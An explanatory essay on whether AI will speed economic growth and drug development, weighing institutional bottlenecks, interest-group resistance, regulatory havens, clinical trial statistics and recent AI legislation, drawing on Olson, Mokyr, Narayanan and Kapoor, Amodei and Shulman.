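Even good evidence may not speed up reviews if the incentives stay the same. A reviewer who approves a harmful drug after relying on AI will be named in the news, along with the victims. Few patients will ever know that they waited three extra months because a reviewer rechecked everything. An agency that wants the time savings would have to decide which checks staff may leave to AI, and take responsibility itself when staff follow those rules and a decision turns out badly.

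## Will institutions change under pressure from AI?

A reviewer who rechecks everything is responding sensibly to the job's incentives, and so are many people who defend a harmful rule. If AI leads to more inventions that a rule delays, the rule does more harm and its opponents have more reason to fight it. Whether they win depends on how much its defenders would lose if the rule changed and how well each side can organise.

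### Why harmful rules last

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a licensing rule costs ten million households $10 each a year and earns 1,000 firms an extra $60,000 each. Society loses $40 million a year. But every firm has good reason to help pay for a lobbyist, while no household will spend an afternoon fighting over $10, especially when the other households would benefit equally without helping.

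Olson later used this idea to explain why West Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain after the Second World War. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had broken up their cartels and lobbies, while Britain's had survived. The timing fits, but countries that are rebuilding and copying technology from richer ones tend to grow fast anyway.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr studied people whose skills or equipment lose value when a new machine arrives. They can't win in the market, so they turn to law or violence. In the seventeenth century several German cities banned the ribbon loom to protect ribbon makers. In England the Luddites smashed textile machines from 1811, but the government sent in thousands of troops and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The outcome depended heavily on which side the state took. Cases like these show that resistance can work, but we can't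 tell from them how often it does.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a ruler may oppose a technology that makes the country richer because new industries can also create merchants and workers strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Francis I of Austria and Nicholas I of Russia both discouraged railways for this reason. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 model, very secure rulers have no need to block change and rulers with strong rivals can't risk it, so rulers in between are the most likely to block it. A foreign threat makes blocking change riskier. Russia began building railways in earnest after it lost the Crimean War.

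In 2011 Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues tested the broader idea that entrenched elites hold back growth. They compared parts of Germany that French armies had occupied after the Revolution with parts they hadn't. The French abolished guilds and aristocratic privileges, and towns in the occupied areas grew faster after 1850. Critics reply that some of these areas had coal, which could explain the growth. Even if the reforms were the cause, it took an invasion to introduce them, and the results didn't appear for half a century.

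Olson's argument also applies to groups that want change. AI companies should be effective at lobbying for faster data centre and power line permits, because they are few and rich and would gain a great deal. They have less reason to lobby for changes to zoning or clinical trial rules, where most of the gains would go to other people.

### People and organisations set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a better model doesn't by itself speed up product development or adoption. Their newsletter of the same name gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century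 technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

They also argue that AI mostly speeds up work that earlier software had already made faster, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan adds that slow adoption also slows invention, because AI now has to learn by doing.

Some human obstacles disappear more easily than this account suggests. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. Then OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. A badly designed menu had caused part of the delay that looked like slow human learning. A company can't change a licensing law or a hospital's contracts by redesigning its product.

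Narayanan and Kapoor want some bottlenecks eased. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people who correctly identify clinical trials as the limit on new medicines often stop there. The three want researchers to ask how to speed up trials, for instance by replacing some tests with simulations.

The economist Tyler Cowen, one of the founders of Fast Grants, guesses in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Over 30 years that would make people about 16% richer than they would otherwise have been. One of his reasons is that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, whatever was invented. China and South Korea show that faster growth is possible, since they grew several times as fast for decades. But they were catching up with richer countries, so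 their example doesn't show that a country already at the frontier could do the same.

Teslo makes a version of this argument about medicine, using the example of Adaptimmune. The company brought two important treatments for rare cancers to market, but scientific success alone wasn't enough to secure its future. It has struggled to survive because the treatments cost so much to develop.

### Fifty years of biology in ten

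Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts many of these limits and still expects extraordinary progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He lists five things that would limit them: the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, physical laws, and "constraints from humans", which include laws and habits. He says regulation or misplaced fear has held back technologies such as nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts.

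Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It could help improve the trial system or create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy, or it could develop laboratory methods that make some human trials unnecessary. He thinks AI could raise the rate of the most important biological discoveries at least tenfold, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

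This forecast depends heavily on how long trials take. Amodei assumes each drug takes about a year from start to finish, with many drugs in trials at once and only a few rounds of learning from the results. Ten years would then allow up to ten rounds, compared with only one at today's pace of about seven years from first trial to approval.

Amodei's reason for expecting faster trials is that most are slow because the drugs barely work. The statistics partly support this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, a simple trial needs about

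16 / d²

patients in each of two groups, where d is the benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.2, the trial needs 400 patients per group. If a better drug raises d to 0.8, it needs only 25.

However, a trial with 25 patients per group would give researchers almost no information about rare side effects. Researchers must treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. A stronger drug also doesn't make a slow disease progress any faster in the comparison group. Even with a better drug, regulators would have to decide whether to accept the risk of approving it early and looking for rare harms afterwards.

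After Amodei repeated the one-year figure in an interview, Teslo argued in Asimov Press that a lack of intelligence is rarely the most important barrier. Amodei also thinks that bureaucracy delays trials unnecessarily. They disagree mainly about whether the rules will change without a deliberate campaign.

In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, another critic, cpwalker, draws on Mokyr's work to argue that Amodei neglects how scientists share knowledge. Faster discovery builds on itself only if researchers can access each other's data and failed experiments, but current incentives often reward keeping both private.

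### Would one permissive country be enough?

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, doubts that regulation could stop a very large economic boom everywhere. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he supposes that AI and robots can do almost all work. If the US then restricted new factories and power plants, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could allow them and raise its income a hundredfold. Other governments would see the wealth, fear the military power that came with it, and relax their own rules.

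Some historical evidence supports this. Basel allowed the ribbon loom that German cities had banned, and became a centre of ribbon-making. Mokyr thinks Europe's division into many states helped inventions survive, because no single ruler could suppress an invention everywhere.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. They cite Britain, which tried to keep its industrial machinery to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machines. People smuggled out both, and the government gave up in the 1840s. The example is weaker than it looks, because Britain was trying to stop foreigners from using the machines, not its own citizens. The smuggling also lasted from the 1780s to the 1840s, a delay that Narayanan and Kapoor would call normal.

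Erdil and Besiroglu also expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it. The comparison seems right for building advanced AI, which governments may want for their own security. It's less convincing for AI in a hospital or a courtroom, where a government loses little military power by blocking it.

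A country can't become a haven just by relaxing its laws, because it would also need chips, robots and AI models, and the US already restricts exports of advanced chips. Leicht warns in an interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (Reed, 2026), that countries without leading AI models of their own could end up with most of the risks and few of the benefits.

How much a haven helps people elsewhere depends on the product. People in other countries can use new software or a better algorithm almost immediately, but a cheap flat in Dubai doesn't help someone who needs to live in San Francisco. Medicines fall in between, because each country decides what its own doctors may prescribe.

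Suppose a country of ten million people approves drugs after one short trial. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, the country has 1,000 patients, and a company that spent $1 billion on a treatment would need $1 million from each to break even. The company therefore needs approval in larger markets too. Data from the small country could help by showing that the drug works and embarrassing slower regulators, but those regulators don't have to accept the evidence. In 2022, the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that its makers had tested only in China, and asked for a trial in several countries.

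### Can AI argue the rules away?

At the dinner with the AI company employee, Teslo brought up housing as a problem that technology alone hasn't solved. Builders have known how to make better homes for decades, yet homes are more expensive than ever because political will is lacking. The employee replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive", and that it already beat professional debaters on several benchmarks. Teslo had no ready answer, but later concluded that a lack of intelligence is still often not what holds change back.

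Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander disagrees, arguing that there was no evolutionary pressure to push human abilities to their limit. But even a brilliant debater may struggle to convince a homeowner to accept a tower block next door, because the homeowner may understand the proposal perfectly and still expect to be worse off. Opponents of the tower can use the same AI. Persuasion is more likely to work on people who are mistaken about their interests, such as those who greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear power.

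AI might do more by making it easier to organise. In the licensing example, an AI assistant could find the rule, explain what it costs a household and write to a legislator, all for a few cents. Having to give up an afternoon is one reason households don't act, and the assistant would remove it. They would still be tempted to leave the work to others, and a thousand machine-written letters may impress a legislator less than one from a major employer.

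The winners could also pay the losers. The licensing rule costs households $100 million a year and earns firms $60 million, so if it were repealed, households could compensate the firms in full and still be $40 million a year better off. The larger the benefits of AI, the easier such deals are to afford. They often fail because the losers don't trust a future government to keep paying, a problem Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise. Paying the full amount at the start can avoid this.

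### Where rules moved and where they didn't

| Case | Urgency | Who would gain | Who would lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Thousands of deaths a day | Almost everyone, within months | No large organised group | The FDA authorised the vaccines within a year |
| HIV drugs, from 1988 | A fatal disease | Patients, who organised | Patients who took drugs that didn't work | The FDA created a faster route in 1992 |
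| Homes in New York and San Francisco | Slow and constant | Future residents, many of whom can't vote there | Neighbours who like things as they are | Strict limits lasted for decades |
| Nuclear power | Low, except in energy crises | Electricity users, by a little each | People who live nearby or fear an accident | Some countries built many reactors and others closed theirs |

Conditions during COVID-19 favoured fast action because the need was urgent, people could see the benefit, and few organised groups stood to lose. The FDA didn't need a new law, because Congress had let it authorise products in an emergency since 2004. The episode shows how fast a regulator can use a power it already has, but it didn't permanently change the rules for ordinary drugs.

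The HIV case better supports the view that AI will create irresistible demand. Activists blockaded the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and four years later the agency created accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease go on sale based on a surrogate endpoint while its maker runs further trials. An online commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* reports a similar prediction for AI, in which the public demands access to AI-designed cures for obesity and other diseases until the FDA has to change. That could happen if AI produces a cure that obviously works. But people can't campaign for a drug that nobody has tested, so the pressure would come too late to help most drugs through their early trials.

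In New York and San Francisco, Shulman says, building restrictions have pushed the price of housing to several times the cost of construction. The huge gains available from building more haven't been enough to change the rules, which counts against his argument. But housing rules sometimes change when the decision covers a wider area. In 2016, Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building across most of its residential land, and construction rose sharply. Planners deciding for a whole city have to weigh the interests of people looking for a home, whereas the people who attend a meeting about one street are mostly its residents.

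Nuclear power has the added difficulty that its electricity looks the same to customers as electricity from a coal plant. France built most of its reactors after the oil shock of 1973, when energy became an urgent national problem and a state-owned company could carry out the plan. AI may now be creating similar demand. One large customer with an urgent need can do more to get a reactor running than millions of households that would each save a few dollars. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart.

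Some companies don't wait for the rules to change. At a conference that Big Think covered, the economist Samuel Hammond gave the example of Uber, which won over passengers while city taxi commissions kept their old system, and so made the commissions almost irrelevant. This works if a company can serve many customers before anyone stops it. A company whose chatbot gives legal advice might be able to do that, but a drug company couldn't, because hospitals won't buy an unapproved drug.

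### AI law is moving in both directions

Laws on AI itself are a current test of whether competition weakens regulation. The EU's AI Act puts duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties by 12 to 16 months, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

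This retreat fits Shulman's argument, since European politicians worry about falling behind the US and China. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, which would have been a reason for delay even without foreign competition. The EU did not repeal the duties, and the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people.

New York and Illinois have added duties for AI developers that take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

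These state laws are weak evidence that regulation will hold back AI's benefits. Publishing a framework costs a large developer very little compared with its revenue, and New York doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a model. The European duties could slow adoption more, because they also affect the banks and employers that use AI. So far, governments seem more willing to ask a few AI companies for information than to impose more paperwork on thousands of ordinary businesses.

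### When waiting is worth it

AI's mistakes can spread as quickly as its benefits. Many hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before anyone outside the company had checked it properly. Doctors miss cases too, but different doctors miss different ones, whereas if a thousand hospitals use the same faulty model, they all make the same mistake at once.

Suppose a new medical AI has a 90% chance of working, in which case it would prevent 100 deaths a month across the country. If it turns out to be faulty, it will cause H deaths a month until someone notices, and either way it takes six months to find out. Using it everywhere straight away saves

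0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × H

lives a month on average. If H is 500, that is 40 lives a month, or 240 over the six months, and a pilot in 5% of hospitals would save only 12. If H is 1,500, immediate use costs 360 lives on average and the pilot costs 18. Waiting is better only if H is above 900.

So a small risk can justify a pilot only if the possible fault is serious. The example also assumes that hospitals can switch off a faulty system. If criminals get hold of a model that helps them attack computer networks or make a weapon, nobody can take it back, and the harm continues after people notice it. That makes the case for caution much stronger.

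People who expect enormous benefits from AI also see some value in limits on speed. According to a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei thinks the pace he describes is close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. In the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that a pause in AI development would achieve more later, when AI's abilities are obvious and governments are more willing to act. A voluntary pause too early might use up the chance to pause. But he thinks governments would have to prepare years in advance, for instance by setting up a way to track advanced chips. There will be no time to negotiate a treaty from scratch if AI software goes from doubling its abilities every year to doubling them every month.

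None of this justifies delay for its own sake. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can buy time, but they object to people who resist self-driving cars even when the cars are safer than human drivers. A pilot that measures injuries gives a city useful information, while a ban that would stay in place whatever the results only protects whoever benefits from it.

### What to watch for

New AI abilities can't settle the argument with Narayanan and Kapoor, because they already expect AI to keep improving quickly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Changes within organisations would be stronger evidence. If most firms that use AI reorganise their work within two or three years and their productivity jumps, adoption is moving faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

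Cowen's forecast is almost impossible to confirm. American growth varies by about two percentage points from year to year, so statisticians would need roughly 60 years of data to distinguish 2.5% growth from 2% with confidence. The forecast would be easy to refute if growth reached 5%, because that would stand out within a few years.

The main measure for testing Amodei's view is how long drugs take to get from their first trial to approval. If 50 years of drug development at the FDA's recent rate of approvals were compressed into ten, the agency would approve about 235 new drugs a year, although a few outstanding drugs could matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Phase 2 success rates should rise years before approvals do. If they rise but trials still take seven years, Amodei will have been right about the science and Teslo about the institutions.

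Comparing countries could test Teslo's view, because AI is available in most of them but their trial rules differ. If trials get faster only where governments reform the rules, regulation was the bottleneck. If they get faster everywhere at a similar rate, AI made it possible to work around the rules.

Shulman's argument depends on a country relaxing its rules, becoming visibly richer than its neighbours, and leading them to relax theirs. Fast growth in the first country would support only half of the argument. The best evidence that persuasion works would be the repeal of a rule whose defenders are well organised, still expect to lose from the change, and have received no compensation. Strict zoning in San Francisco would be a good place to look.
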